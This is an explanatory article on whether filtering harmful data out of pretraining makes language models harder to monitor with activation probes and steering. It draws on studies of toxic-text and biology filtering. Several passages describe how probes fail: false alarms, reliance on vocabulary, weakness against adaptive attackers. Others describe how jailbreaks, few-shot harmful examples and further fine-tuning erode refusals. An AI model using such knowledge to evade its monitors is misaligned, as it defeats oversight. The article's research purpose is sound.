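# Does withholding dangerous knowledge from pretraining make an AI model harder to monitor later?

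## Filtering, unlearning, probing and steering: the ideas needed

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It picks up most of its abilities from the text its developer trains it on, which for the leading models includes a large part of the public internet. Some of that text is material developers would rather keep away from a model, such as racist abuse or laboratory detail relevant to biological weapons. Developers can remove this material before training. Alternatively, they can train on everything, then remove what the model learned from the material, suppress it, or watch for users who try to draw on it.

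Many developers do some of both. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, favours layering safeguards in this way because each one has known failures. But layers help most when they don't undermine one another, and filtering might make a model harder to monitor later. Several monitoring methods read a model's internal state, and a model trained on very little text about a subject may have no clear internal state to read. Experiments so far have given mixed results, and understanding them requires a few ideas from machine learning.

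### Where each method acts

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections between its internal units) to improve its predictions. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in a particular way. In post-training, which is shorter, the developer shows the base model good answers, or rewards the outputs that human raters prefer, until it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

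Post-training mostly changes what a model does with its knowledge and changes the knowledge itself much less. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, argue that once a capability exists in a base model, it is extremely hard to remove. A model that refuses to discuss a poison may well still contain the information. A user can often extract it by finding the right wording (a "jailbreak") or by training the model a little further.

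Data filtering happens before pretraining. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used a classifier to find and remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch on the rest. Many filters drop whole documents, but Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens, the words and word fragments a model processes, which lets them keep the harmless remainder of a page. With either method, the developer has to choose what to remove before an expensive training run, and correcting a bad choice may require another run.

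Unlearning means training a pretrained model further to remove unwanted knowledge. One technique, circuit breaking, changes the numbers the model computes internally. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes it as training that preserves those numbers for harmless text but, for harmful text, pushes them at right angles to their old values to scramble whatever the model would have done next. Filtering is an alternative to unlearning, but researchers can also use it to judge how complete unlearning is, by comparing the unlearned model with a retain-only model, which never trained on the target data.

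Probing and steering are applied last, while the model is running. A probe reads the model's internal numbers and can raise an alarm, and steering changes those numbers. Both work only if whoever runs the model chooses to use them. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine without the developer's probes. Filtering and unlearning affect the weights themselves, so a downloaded copy keeps their effects, although further training may undo them.

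### Concepts as directions

Each layer of a model turns every token into a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Two numbers can mark a point on a sheet of paper, three can mark a point in a room, and a longer list marks a point in a space with more dimensions. Nobody can picture a space with thousands of dimensions, but distances, angles and directions work the same way there.

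Much research on the insides of models rests on the idea that concepts correspond to directions in this space. A mention of a dog shifts the activations one way, and a switch into French shifts them another. In the simplest version, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use as the starting point of their survey, an activation *h* is a weighted sum:

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

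Each *w* is the direction of one concept, and each *f* is how strongly that concept is present. For any passage, most of the *f*s are zero.

A language model probably has to represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, but a space with 1,000 dimensions holds at most 1,000 directions that are all at right angles to one another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks get around this limit by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works because most concepts are absent from most passages, so two concepts with overlapping directions rarely appear together.

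Concepts whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Suppose the directions for "poison" and "medicine" both have length 1 and lie 60 degrees apart. Their overlap, the cosine of that angle, is 0.5. A passage that concerns medicine at strength 1, and poison not at all, then gives a reading of 0.5 along the poison direction. To avoid false alarms, a poison detector needs a threshold above 0.5, so it will miss fainter mentions of poison.

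How much this hurts depends on the method used to read the concepts. Shi and colleagues consider two concepts squeezed into a single dimension. A linear reader, which can only take weighted sums, leaves at least half of the variation in each concept unexplained. A reader with a simple cut-off recovers nearly all of it as the concepts become rarer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to linear probes, since a probe normally has to read one concept rather than all of them at once. It is also unclear how much carries over from toy networks to real ones, as *Toy Models of Superposition* warned.

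In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed that a concept is less likely to get a clean direction if it is rare in the training data, because it ends up sharing its direction with more common, unrelated concepts. They call the degree of overlap entanglement and define a numerical measure of it. Filtering deliberately makes a concept rare, so if they are right, it should also make the concept more entangled. Much of the worry that filtering makes models harder to monitor comes from this hypothesis.

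### How a probe works

A linear probe is one of the simplest classifiers. The developer collects texts with labels, such as harmful and harmless, runs each one through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer, often near the middle. A fitting procedure then finds a weight for each number in the activation so that the weighted sum is high for harmful texts and low for harmless ones. Together, the weights form a direction, and the weighted sum is the text's score, which measures how far its activation lies along that direction. The developer then chooses a threshold. The probe scores each new message as the model processes it, and a score above the threshold sets off an alarm.

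Probes can save money because they reuse activations that the first model computes anyway, whereas having a second language model read every message could double the bill. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe work at Google DeepMind that led to probes screening for cyberattack requests in its Gemini models. Some of their probes are more complex than linear ones but work on the same principle. They also found that probes trained on short messages did poorly on long ones, and that none of their improvements did much against attackers who adapt to the defence.

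A successful probe shows that some information is present and readable, but not that the model uses it. Shi and colleagues point out that even networks with random weights make many properties of their input readable, so a probe can pick up something that plays no part in the model's computation. A probe that recognises virology in a filtered model is therefore no evidence that the model can do virology.

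Having few examples to train a probe is a different problem from having few documents on a subject in pretraining. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) addresses only the first. With between one and ten harmful examples, adding many harmless ones generally worked better than keeping the two classes balanced, and larger models needed fewer harmful examples. These results are encouraging for monitoring rare behaviours, but they leave the effect of filtering open, because a developer may have thousands of labelled examples for a subject that barely appears in the model's pretraining data.

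### A million messages

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate probe can give mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 messages, 100 of them harmful, and its probe catches 95% of the harmful messages and gives a false alarm on 1% of the others. Staff would see 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones (1% of the 999,900 harmless messages), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. This happens because harmless messages outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to one. For half of the alarms to be real, with detection unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to roughly one in 10,500 harmless messages.

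The assumed 95% detection rate is also generous. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, treat a 1% false-alarm rate as the strict setting for a deployed monitor, and they cite an earlier probe that detected 43% of cases at that rate on unfamiliar data. On the million messages, such a probe would give 43 true alarms and the same 10,000 false ones.

Headline scores tend not to show how many harmful cases a monitor misses when false alarms are kept low. Researchers often report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) describes a monitor that used both activations and outwardly observable signals and reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set. With the threshold set to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught only 64% of the harmful cases.

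A false alarm can trigger a second check instead of blocking the user, though. Sending 10,000 messages to a slower, more careful checker means rechecking only 1% of the traffic. Kramár and colleagues similarly use a probe for the clear cases and a language model for the uncertain ones. The language model handled less than 10% of messages, and the combination still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone.

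If filtering slightly raises a probe's scores on harmless messages, the AUROC might barely change even though the probe produces thousands more false alarms at a strict threshold. Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered models are therefore most useful when they report the detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate. Accuracy on a balanced test set is much less informative.

### Steering

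Steering uses the same geometry to change the model's behaviour. As the model runs, the developer adds a multiple of a direction *v* to its activations *h*, so that *h* becomes *h* + *αv*. A positive *α* strengthens the trait that *v* represents, and a negative *α* weakens it. Li and colleagues use a version called inference-time intervention, which adds the vector only at the internal components where a probe best separates toxic from harmless text.

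Overlap also causes trouble for steering. With the 60-degree angle from before, moving the activations four units away from "poison" also moves them two units away from "medicine". Strong steering does damage even without a bad overlap. Shi and colleagues describe a benchmark in which stronger steering made models worse at following instructions under every method tested, and asking for the wanted behaviour in the prompt scored higher than any steering method. A steering direction that disturbs little else is therefore worth having, but if entanglement grows as a concept gets rarer, filtering may leave the model without one.

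### Safer, and perhaps harder to read

A model that never learned how to grow a pathogen can't reveal the method under any jailbreak, which is a strong argument for filtering when the filter works. But developers still need a monitor, because O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information provided in context, for example through a search tool. A probe can detect this only if the model's activations differ between the dangerous passage and an ordinary one. A model trained on plenty of biology may distinguish the two finely, while a model without that training might process both as similar technical prose.

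Rathi and Radford discuss a related concern, that a model may need to know a subject to refuse questions about it properly, but they found the opposite in their own experiments on medicine. A missed alarm also does less harm when the model has little dangerous knowledge to reveal, so probe accuracy alone can't show whether filtering leaves a system safer.

Developers increasingly have to set out that kind of judgement in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the practice became formal in the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

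### What "harder to monitor" could mean

The phrase covers three separate questions, and an answer to one may tell us little about the others:

- **Does the ability remain?** Researchers test this by questioning the model, and by training it further to see how quickly the ability returns. Whatever is left, or comes back easily, is residual capability.
- **Can a monitor recognise the subject matter?** This only requires telling a passage about pathogens from a passage about something else.
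- **Can a monitor recognise the behaviour or the intent?** Here the monitor has to tell a user planning harm from a student with an exam, or a model that is lying from one that is mistaken.

Probes can seem to recognise intent when they have only learned to recognise the subject, or even just the vocabulary. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless requests and got more than 98% accuracy on familiar data. But the probes gave false alarms on 40 to 80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process, which means stopping a program. When the researchers replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with something innocent and kept the sentence structure, accuracy fell by 60 to 90 percentage points. Intent is also hard to judge in real traffic, because requests from attackers and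 from people defending computer systems look very similar, as Kramár and colleagues note. Filtering might affect how well probes judge intent without affecting how well they recognise vocabulary, or it might affect neither.

The answers may also depend on what a developer withholds. Knowledge is precise information, such as a scientific or engineering fact, and O'Brien and colleagues describe it as coming from a small subset of the training documents. A propensity is a tendency to behave in some way, such as writing toxic text or going along with harmful requests, and it needs no precise information. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes what a system tends to do from what it can do, which is its capability. More of a capability normally means a better score, but a system can fail by having too much or too little of a propensity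 such as risk aversion. To measure propensities, Romero and colleagues follow the method of *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) and mark, for each test item, the range within which the tendency leads to the right response.

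## Toxic text: the experiment behind the entanglement claim

By 2022 the developers of several well-known language models, including T5, Gopher and LaMDA, were filtering toxic text out of their training data, but they published little about the filters' other effects. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) investigated those effects in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, a broader study for which they pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each. For one set of tests, they took C4, a large public collection of web pages, and removed every document that Perspective API, an automatic rating tool, scored above a chosen toxicity threshold. Their strictest filter left 61% of the data.

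The researchers gave each model the start of a passage and rated how toxic its continuation was. Separately, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples to test how well it could identify toxic text. Compared with no filtering, the strictest filter reduced toxic output by 52% but reduced performance at identifying toxicity by 5%. A reversed filter, which removed the least toxic 8% of the data, improved identification by 1.4% and increased toxic output by 16%.

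Most of the 5% loss came from the hardest tests. On ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minority groups, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. On the fourth round of DynaHate, an adversarial test, it fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The DynaHate result is more worrying because monitors have to work against people who are trying to fool them.

The filtered datasets were also smaller, and less data could hurt identification by itself. That probably isn't the main cause, because when the same researchers filtered C4 for writing quality and kept only 46% of it, identification improved by 1.8%. Every model was fine-tuned on full sets of labelled examples, but these didn't make up for what pretraining had left out. However, fine-tuning changes the whole model, whereas a probe leaves it unchanged, so these results don't show directly how filtering affects a model's activations.

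Longpre and colleagues treated all this as a trade-off for developers to settle based on a model's purpose. Two years later, Li and colleagues argued that developers could avoid much of that trade-off. Since post-training tends to bypass a model's toxic habits without erasing them, they proposed training the model on plenty of toxic text so that it forms a clear concept of toxicity, then using that concept to steer it away from toxic output.

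### Measuring entanglement

Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as the overlap between its direction and whichever other direction it overlaps with most:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, taken over every other concept *j*

Each *v* has length 1, so each product is a cosine. If "poison" overlaps with "medicine" by 0.5 and with everything else by 0.1 or less, its entanglement is 0.5. The vertical bars remove the sign, so two concepts that point in exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −1, are completely entangled. This is because any push along one is an equal push against the other.

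The Welch bound, a result from signal processing, gives the smallest possible value for the largest overlap when a model fits *N* directions into a smaller number of dimensions, *M*:

√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*))

For 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is √(8/44), or about 0.43. However the network arranges the 12 directions, at least one of them must lie within about 65 degrees of another direction or its opposite.

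The same bound is very weak for a real language model. As the number of concepts grows, it approaches 1/√*M*, which is only about 0.03 for a model with 1,024 dimensions. So the bound doesn't imply that a rare concept in a real model must overlap heavily with another one. Training might still produce heavy overlap, but only an experiment can show whether it does.

Li and colleagues first tried a toy version with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions. They generated data from three Markov chains, which choose each symbol based on the one before. Each chain cycled through the same four symbols in its own way and could produce four distinct sequences. Each of the 12 sequences counted as a concept. One chain supplied less training data than the other two. The researchers varied how much less, and trained ten tiny transformers (the type of network behind most language models) at each level. They then trained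 probes to detect each concept and used the probes' weights as the concept's direction.

Concepts from the two well-represented chains had an average entanglement of around 0.8. Concepts from the rare chain started higher, but as their share of the data grew, their entanglement dropped sharply towards that level. This is the cleanest evidence for the hypothesis, because only the amount of data changed. But even the common concepts were heavily entangled, since 0.8 is far above the minimum of 0.43. Entanglement can't exceed 1, so rarity could add only about 0.2.

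Real concepts also differ from Markov chains because many of them occur together. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) examines how this affects the way networks store words. In one network, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, where directions can overlap usefully when words tend to appear together. The other 4,073 were in non-linear superposition, where the network relies more on filtering out interference. This fits the idea that common concepts are easier to read with linear tools. It also means some overlap is useful. Toxic writing is often angry, so the directions for toxicity and anger may well overlap. The entanglement score counts that the same as an overlap between toxicity and an unrelated concept.

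### A small model trained on 4chan

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on C4 and posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added 4chan posts in steps of 5%, up to 25% of the data. They trained each mixture twice, from different random starting points. The 25% maximum was a deliberate exaggeration, and they advise against using that much.

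They then trained a linear probe on each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to separate toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. They compared only the two extremes, 0% and 25% toxic data. Probes on the 25% model were more accurate by about one percentage point on average (95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.18). That model also had more heads where the probe did especially well, which matters because steering acts only on the best heads.

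One point isn't much, and the confidence interval makes it look more certain than it is. The interval reflects differences among heads, and all the heads in a model come from the same training run. It therefore gives little indication of how much the result would change if someone trained another pair of models.

The gain might also come from vocabulary, as with the probes Wang and colleagues tested, since a model trained on 4chan has seen many more slurs. There is some evidence against this explanation. ToxiGen focuses on implicit hate speech, so a probe has fewer obvious words to rely on. Li and colleagues also looked up the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction and judged about 11 of them toxic in the 4chan model, against about 6 in the clean one. This suggests that the 4chan model's direction is somewhat more specific to toxicity, although the counts are small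 and depend on which words one considers toxic.

Li and colleagues calculated entanglement only for the toy transformers and inferred it from the probes for the language model, Olmo-1B. They also report plain accuracy, which doesn't show how well the probes would perform at the low false-alarm rates a deployed monitor needs. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that its probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. It also found that probes trained on a base model kept a similar AUROC on its post-trained successors, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. A gain in a base model like Olmo-1B could therefore plausibly persist after post-training.

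### Steering at equal cost

The steering results are much larger than the probe result. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths and had the models continue 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from Real Toxicity Prompts, unfinished passages that tend to draw out toxic continuations. They scored the output's toxicity from 0 to 100 with Perspective API. They also tried asking the model to be respectful. The last column of the table shows loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary web text.

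| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, untreated | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean, prompting | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean, weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean, strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% toxic, untreated | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% toxic, prompting | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
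| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% toxic, medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% toxic, strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the model trained on 10% toxic data is clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it becomes much less toxic than the clean model, and with strong steering its ToxiGen score drops almost to zero.

Strong steering also makes the model much worse at predicting text, though. A loss of 2.62 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.23 raises that to about 25. At the medium and strong settings, the toxic-data model's loss rose roughly twice as much as the clean model's. If its toxicity direction were less entangled, steering should have raised its loss less. The same setting may push the two models by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare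 cases where they ended up with similar losses.

With weak steering, the two models have almost identical losses (2.63 and 2.65), and the toxic-data model does better on both tests, by 20 points on ToxiGen and nearly 5 on Real Toxicity Prompts. It also does better on both when the only treatment is a prompt. The next close match in loss is between the clean model under strong steering (2.88) and the toxic-data model under medium steering (2.85). Here the toxic-data model does much better on ToxiGen (8.2 to 19.8) but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts (14.3 to 13.3). There is no clean model to compare with the toxic-data model at a loss of 3.23.

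The evidence for better control is good for gentle steering and mixed for heavier steering. ToxiGen may also be an easier test for this method than Real Toxicity Prompts, because the earlier probes were trained on ToxiGen statements and the steering directions may have come from those same probes.

Li and colleagues also tried two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers, helped only a little more when the model had seen toxic text. After fine-tuning, the model with 10% toxic data scored 37.6 on ToxiGen, compared with 39.3 for the clean model. The difference was much larger after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The clean model then scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and 29.7 on Real Toxicity Prompts, while the model with 10% toxic data scored 27.5 and 13.0. Their losses were almost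 the same (2.71 and 2.73).

The DPO result may be the most useful one for developers, because DPO changes the weights and its effect stays with a downloaded copy of the model. Without steering, a downloaded copy of the toxic-data model is more toxic than a copy of the other model. DPO doesn't rely on a probe or a chosen direction, so its success suggests that exposure to toxic text makes a model easier to correct, but doesn't show that cleaner geometry is the reason.

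A final test used an automated attack that searches for wording likely to draw out harmful answers. Without steering, the attack succeeded on about 80% of 200 requests against each model. Strong steering reduced this to 46% for the clean model and 38.5% for the toxic-data model. The gap was 15 requests, about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be due to chance. Strong steering also damaged the toxic-data model more than weaker steering did, and a model that writes worse text in general may fail to give a usable harmful answer for that reason alone.

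### Was it the toxicity?

Because the amount of clean text stayed fixed, the models with more toxic data also trained on more data overall, up to 25.7 billion tokens instead of 20.1 billion. Li and colleagues checked whether the extra data affected general knowledge by comparing models at the same number of training tokens. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, stayed between 31.2% and 32.8%. They don't report the same check for the probes or the steering.

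A more informative control would add the same amount of harmless forum posts. Besides being more toxic than C4, 4chan is more informal and argumentative, and it contains more slang. Exposure to that style might help a model tell abuse from ordinary rudeness. If so, a developer could get some of the benefit from text that isn't toxic.

Steered models became less toxic as the share of 4chan text rose to 10%, then more toxic again, although they stayed less toxic than the clean model. Models trained with DPO followed a similar curve and were least toxic at 10% or 15%. A cleaner direction alone would not explain the rebound. More toxic data likely improves the model's concept of toxicity but also strengthens its tendency to produce toxic text, which eventually becomes too strong for the treatment to remove fully. When Li and colleagues asked the untreated models directly whether a statement was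 toxic, the models' answers kept improving as the share of toxic data rose. The best mixture for steering may therefore differ from the best mixture for monitoring.

Developers rarely consider adding 4chan to a clean dataset, as this experiment did. They usually decide whether to remove toxic text from ordinary web data, which contains much less of it than the mixture behind the headline results. In the unfiltered C4 that Longpre and colleagues used, only about 5% of the data scored above 0.9 on Perspective API's scale from 0 to 1. The 5% mixture is perhaps the closest match, and after DPO it scored 33.9 on ToxiGen and 19.9 on Real Toxicity Prompts, still a clear improvement on the clean model. On this evidence, filtering out all toxic text could make a model noticeably more toxic after DPO.

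Developers don't seem to have changed their approach. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes automated filtering of sexual content and personal data from pretraining text, and plans for more targeted detection of individual harms.

No direct replication of the Olmo-1B experiment appears to have come out by December 2026. The closest follow-up on monitoring is by Rathi and Radford, who tested probes on models trained with medical text removed.

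### How common does a concept need to be?

Other evidence on frequency comes from factual knowledge. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied facts such as which city is the capital of which country. For each type of fact, they looked for a single linear rule that turns the model's internal representation of the subject (France) into its representation of the answer (Paris):

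*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* and *o* are the activations for the subject and the answer, and the matrix *W* and vector *b* are the same for every country. They tested a rule by using it to edit the activations and checking how often the model switched to the intended answer. They also counted how often each subject and answer appeared together in the training data.

The two measures had a correlation of 0.82. The edits worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times for a model with 7 billion parameters, 2,000 times for one with 6 billion and 4,000 times for one with 1 billion. It didn't matter whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

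One exception is especially relevant to filtering. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average, yet the 7-billion-parameter model named the right constellation 84% of the time when given a few examples. The linear rule worked in only 44% of edits. The model had the ability without a clean linear form, which is a small-scale example of what people worry about with filtered models. A filter that misses a few documents on a subject might produce the same result.

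But Merullo and colleagues found only two such cases among 24 types of fact. In most of the others, ability and linear form developed together, so when a fact was too rare to have a clean linear rule, the model usually recalled it poorly too. A probe can still work where the linear rule fails, because a monitor only has to detect that a conversation is about constellations, which is much easier than working out which constellation a star belongs to. The thresholds also apply to facts with a subject and an answer, which toxicity isn't, so a developer can't use them to decide how many toxic documents to keep.

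The thresholds suggest that larger models need fewer examples, though three models are too few to be sure. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found something similar for low-quality text. They trained models of different sizes on a sample of raw web pages and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions however long it trained. Given enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters predicted text best when they had learned from the unfiltered pages. Larger models even benefited from documents whose words the researchers had randomly shuffled.

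Those experiments measure quality and general prediction, so they can't show how toxic text affects a probe. But they make it risky to apply the 10% figure, which came from a model with about a billion parameters, to a model hundreds of times larger. If large models learn clear concepts from fewer examples, the small amount of toxic text that gets through an ordinary filter might be enough, and adding more would help little. Large models might instead benefit from toxic text even more than small ones do. No published experiment distinguishes these possibilities.

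### Rewriting harmful text

A developer can also keep harmful subjects in the data but change how the text presents them. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and used a language model to rewrite the moderately harmful text with added context and explanation. In one example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The most harmful text was turned into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and into educational articles about the ethics involved.

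The researchers pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material, then gave them safety training, after which almost all the models refused harmful requests. Differences appeared only after further training on mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful but tend to weaken refusals. The model pretrained on raw web text then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, and the one pretrained on only the safest text complied with 43.8%. Adding the rewritten text to the safe data lowered the rate to 33.6%, the refusal dialogues lowered it to 25.1%, and the ethics articles lowered it to 20.0%. Average scores on standard benchmarks stayed between 42.7% and 43.5%, so a general loss of ability doesn't explain the pattern.

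Maini and colleagues take this to mean that a model has to meet harmful material to learn how to respond to it. The increase from 38.8% to 43.8% supports that interpretation, but it is modest. The larger improvements came from adding text that demonstrates refusal or argues for it. Such text could work just by giving the model more practice at refusing, so these improvements don't show that the model has a better concept of harm.

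The researchers also tested a method closer to monitoring. They inserted a special warning marker into harmful passages during pretraining, so the model learned to predict the marker when text was turning harmful. As the finished model wrote, a search procedure used these predictions to compare several possible continuations and discard the half most likely to lead to the marker. Compliance after the mathematics training fell to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the researchers introduced the marker only in post-training. A developer who removes all the harmful text can't use this method, because there are no harmful passages left to mark.

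Later work supports adding safety material. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares models that received safety text in the last part of pretraining with models that received ordinary web text. Subsequent training eroded refusals in both groups, but less in the models given safety text. The erosion was 7.2 versus 11.8 on one set of harmful requests, and 35.7 versus 51.2 on another. Most of the benefit remained when the model saw each safety document only once. These results are not evidence against deletion, since a developer could both filter out harmful text and add safety text.

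*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found that deleting toxic sentences from the training data reduced social bias in small models more than rewriting them did. About 3.4% of the sentences were toxic. Rewriting them with a language model reduced bias only slightly, while removing them reduced it significantly but slightly lowered performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences lowered performance by a similar amount but didn't reduce bias as much, so the toxic sentences themselves were responsible. The Olmo-1B experiment lacks this kind of control.

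The two sets of results can be reconciled because they concern different things. The BabyLM experiments measured how biased a model is straight after pretraining. Longpre and colleagues, and Li and colleagues, also found that models trained on less toxic text produce less of it when left untreated. Maini and colleagues measured whether refusals survive further training. Filtering can therefore reduce bias and toxicity straight after pretraining but still make refusals less likely to survive further training.

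O'Brien and colleagues retested the models from *Safety Pretraining* with a wider range of attacks. The filtered versions didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and prompts containing a few examples of harmful answers could also get past their safeguards. By contrast, when O'Brien and colleagues filtered out biology, the filtered models held up well against further training. They suspect that the need to see bad examples applies to propensities such as toxicity but not to precise knowledge.

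## Biology knowledge: filtered language models and protein models

Filtering has had its most encouraging results on specialised knowledge such as biology. A model that was never trained on a particular laboratory finding can't easily assemble it from the rest of the web. Deleting toxic pages, by contrast, leaves a model able to be toxic, because it can put together an insult from ordinary words.

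*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, is one of the most detailed public studies. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, and the University of Oxford released it in August 2025 and revised it in 2026. They pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens. The models had the same design and amount of training, and only their data differed, so differences between them should come mostly from the filtering.

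The filter first runs a keyword search, which takes little computation, on more than 400 million documents and passes about 90% of them without further checks. A small classifier then selects which of the remaining documents to drop. Building and running the filter took 0.83% of the computation needed to train one model, so the added computation is a weak argument against filtering.

The researchers compared two main settings. The strong filter skips the classifier and drops every document the keyword search flags. It removed 8.4% of documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.4% in a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weak filter is identical in the main phase but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed 5.0%. The researchers filled that gap with documents that the keyword search had flagged and the classifier had cleared.

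On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the keyword search on its own caught 98% of the documents the researchers wanted to remove, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. This could affect monitoring because a probe has to separate dangerous biology from similar harmless biology, and a model trained on data filtered this way has seen less of both.

### A test that rewards guessing

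O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions with four options each. As a proxy for dangerous knowledge, specialists wrote questions about harmless background knowledge related to biological threats, so that researchers can publish results without publishing anything dangerous. A low score suggests that a model lacks this background, but a high score doesn't show that it could help anyone build a weapon, which would take much more than recalling facts.

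The test also makes filters look worse than they are, because a filtered model that knows nothing about the subject could score far above the 25% expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. Three larger language models that saw only the four options, without the question, scored between 50% and 55%.

The researchers made two stricter versions of the test. For the first, they removed the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly without seeing the question, which left 868. For the second, called a cloze test, they attached each answer to the question separately, measured the probability the model assigned to it, corrected for length, and counted the most probable answer as the model's choice. They left out 197 questions that make no sense in this format, such as those with "all of the above" as an option.

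| Training data | All questions | Guessable questions removed | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

On the full test, the filtered models appear to have lost less than half of their advantage over random guessing. On the cloze test, which has 1,076 questions, they lost all of it, since neither score differs from the 25% expected from guessing by more than sampling error would explain. General knowledge scores barely changed under the weak filter and fell by nearly two points under the strong one.

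### What the filtered models still knew

The middle column excludes the guessable questions, yet the filtered models still scored 34% to 35%, too far above the 25% expected from guessing to be luck. They might have kept some knowledge that shows up only when they can compare answer options.

However, the reported figures suggest that many questions in the stricter version can still be guessed. The best of the three guessing models, which answer without reading the questions, got 54.7% of the full test right, or about 696 questions. Excluding the 405 that all three guessed correctly, it got about 291 of the remaining 868 right, or 34%. Although the comparison isn't exact, because that model was about ten times larger than the filtered models and had presumably learned more biology, it makes their scores of 34% to 35% on the stricter version weak evidence of residual knowledge.

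Guessing also depends partly on knowing biology. On the 405 guessable questions, the unfiltered model scored 73% and the strongly filtered one scored 49%. Filtering should have made little difference if the models were only picking the longest answer. They were probably also judging which options sounded right, which takes some familiarity with the subject.

A failed experiment by O'Brien and colleagues supports this reading. They added deliberately false biology documents to the filtered data, expecting to weaken the models' knowledge further, but test scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit shortcuts in the tests. If so, a model can learn a subject's language without its facts, and the language may be enough for a monitor that only has to detect the subject.

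The researchers checked two other explanations for the low scores. One was that the filter had removed exam-style text, leaving the models bad at multiple-choice tests. Practice on nearly 99,000 such questions raised the filtered and unfiltered models by about two points each, so the gap stayed. The other was that the models had the facts in some suppressed form. To test this, the researchers looked for changes to a running model's activations that would make it answer correctly. These changes helped on multiple-choice questions but not on the cloze test, which is hard to explain if the models had the facts.

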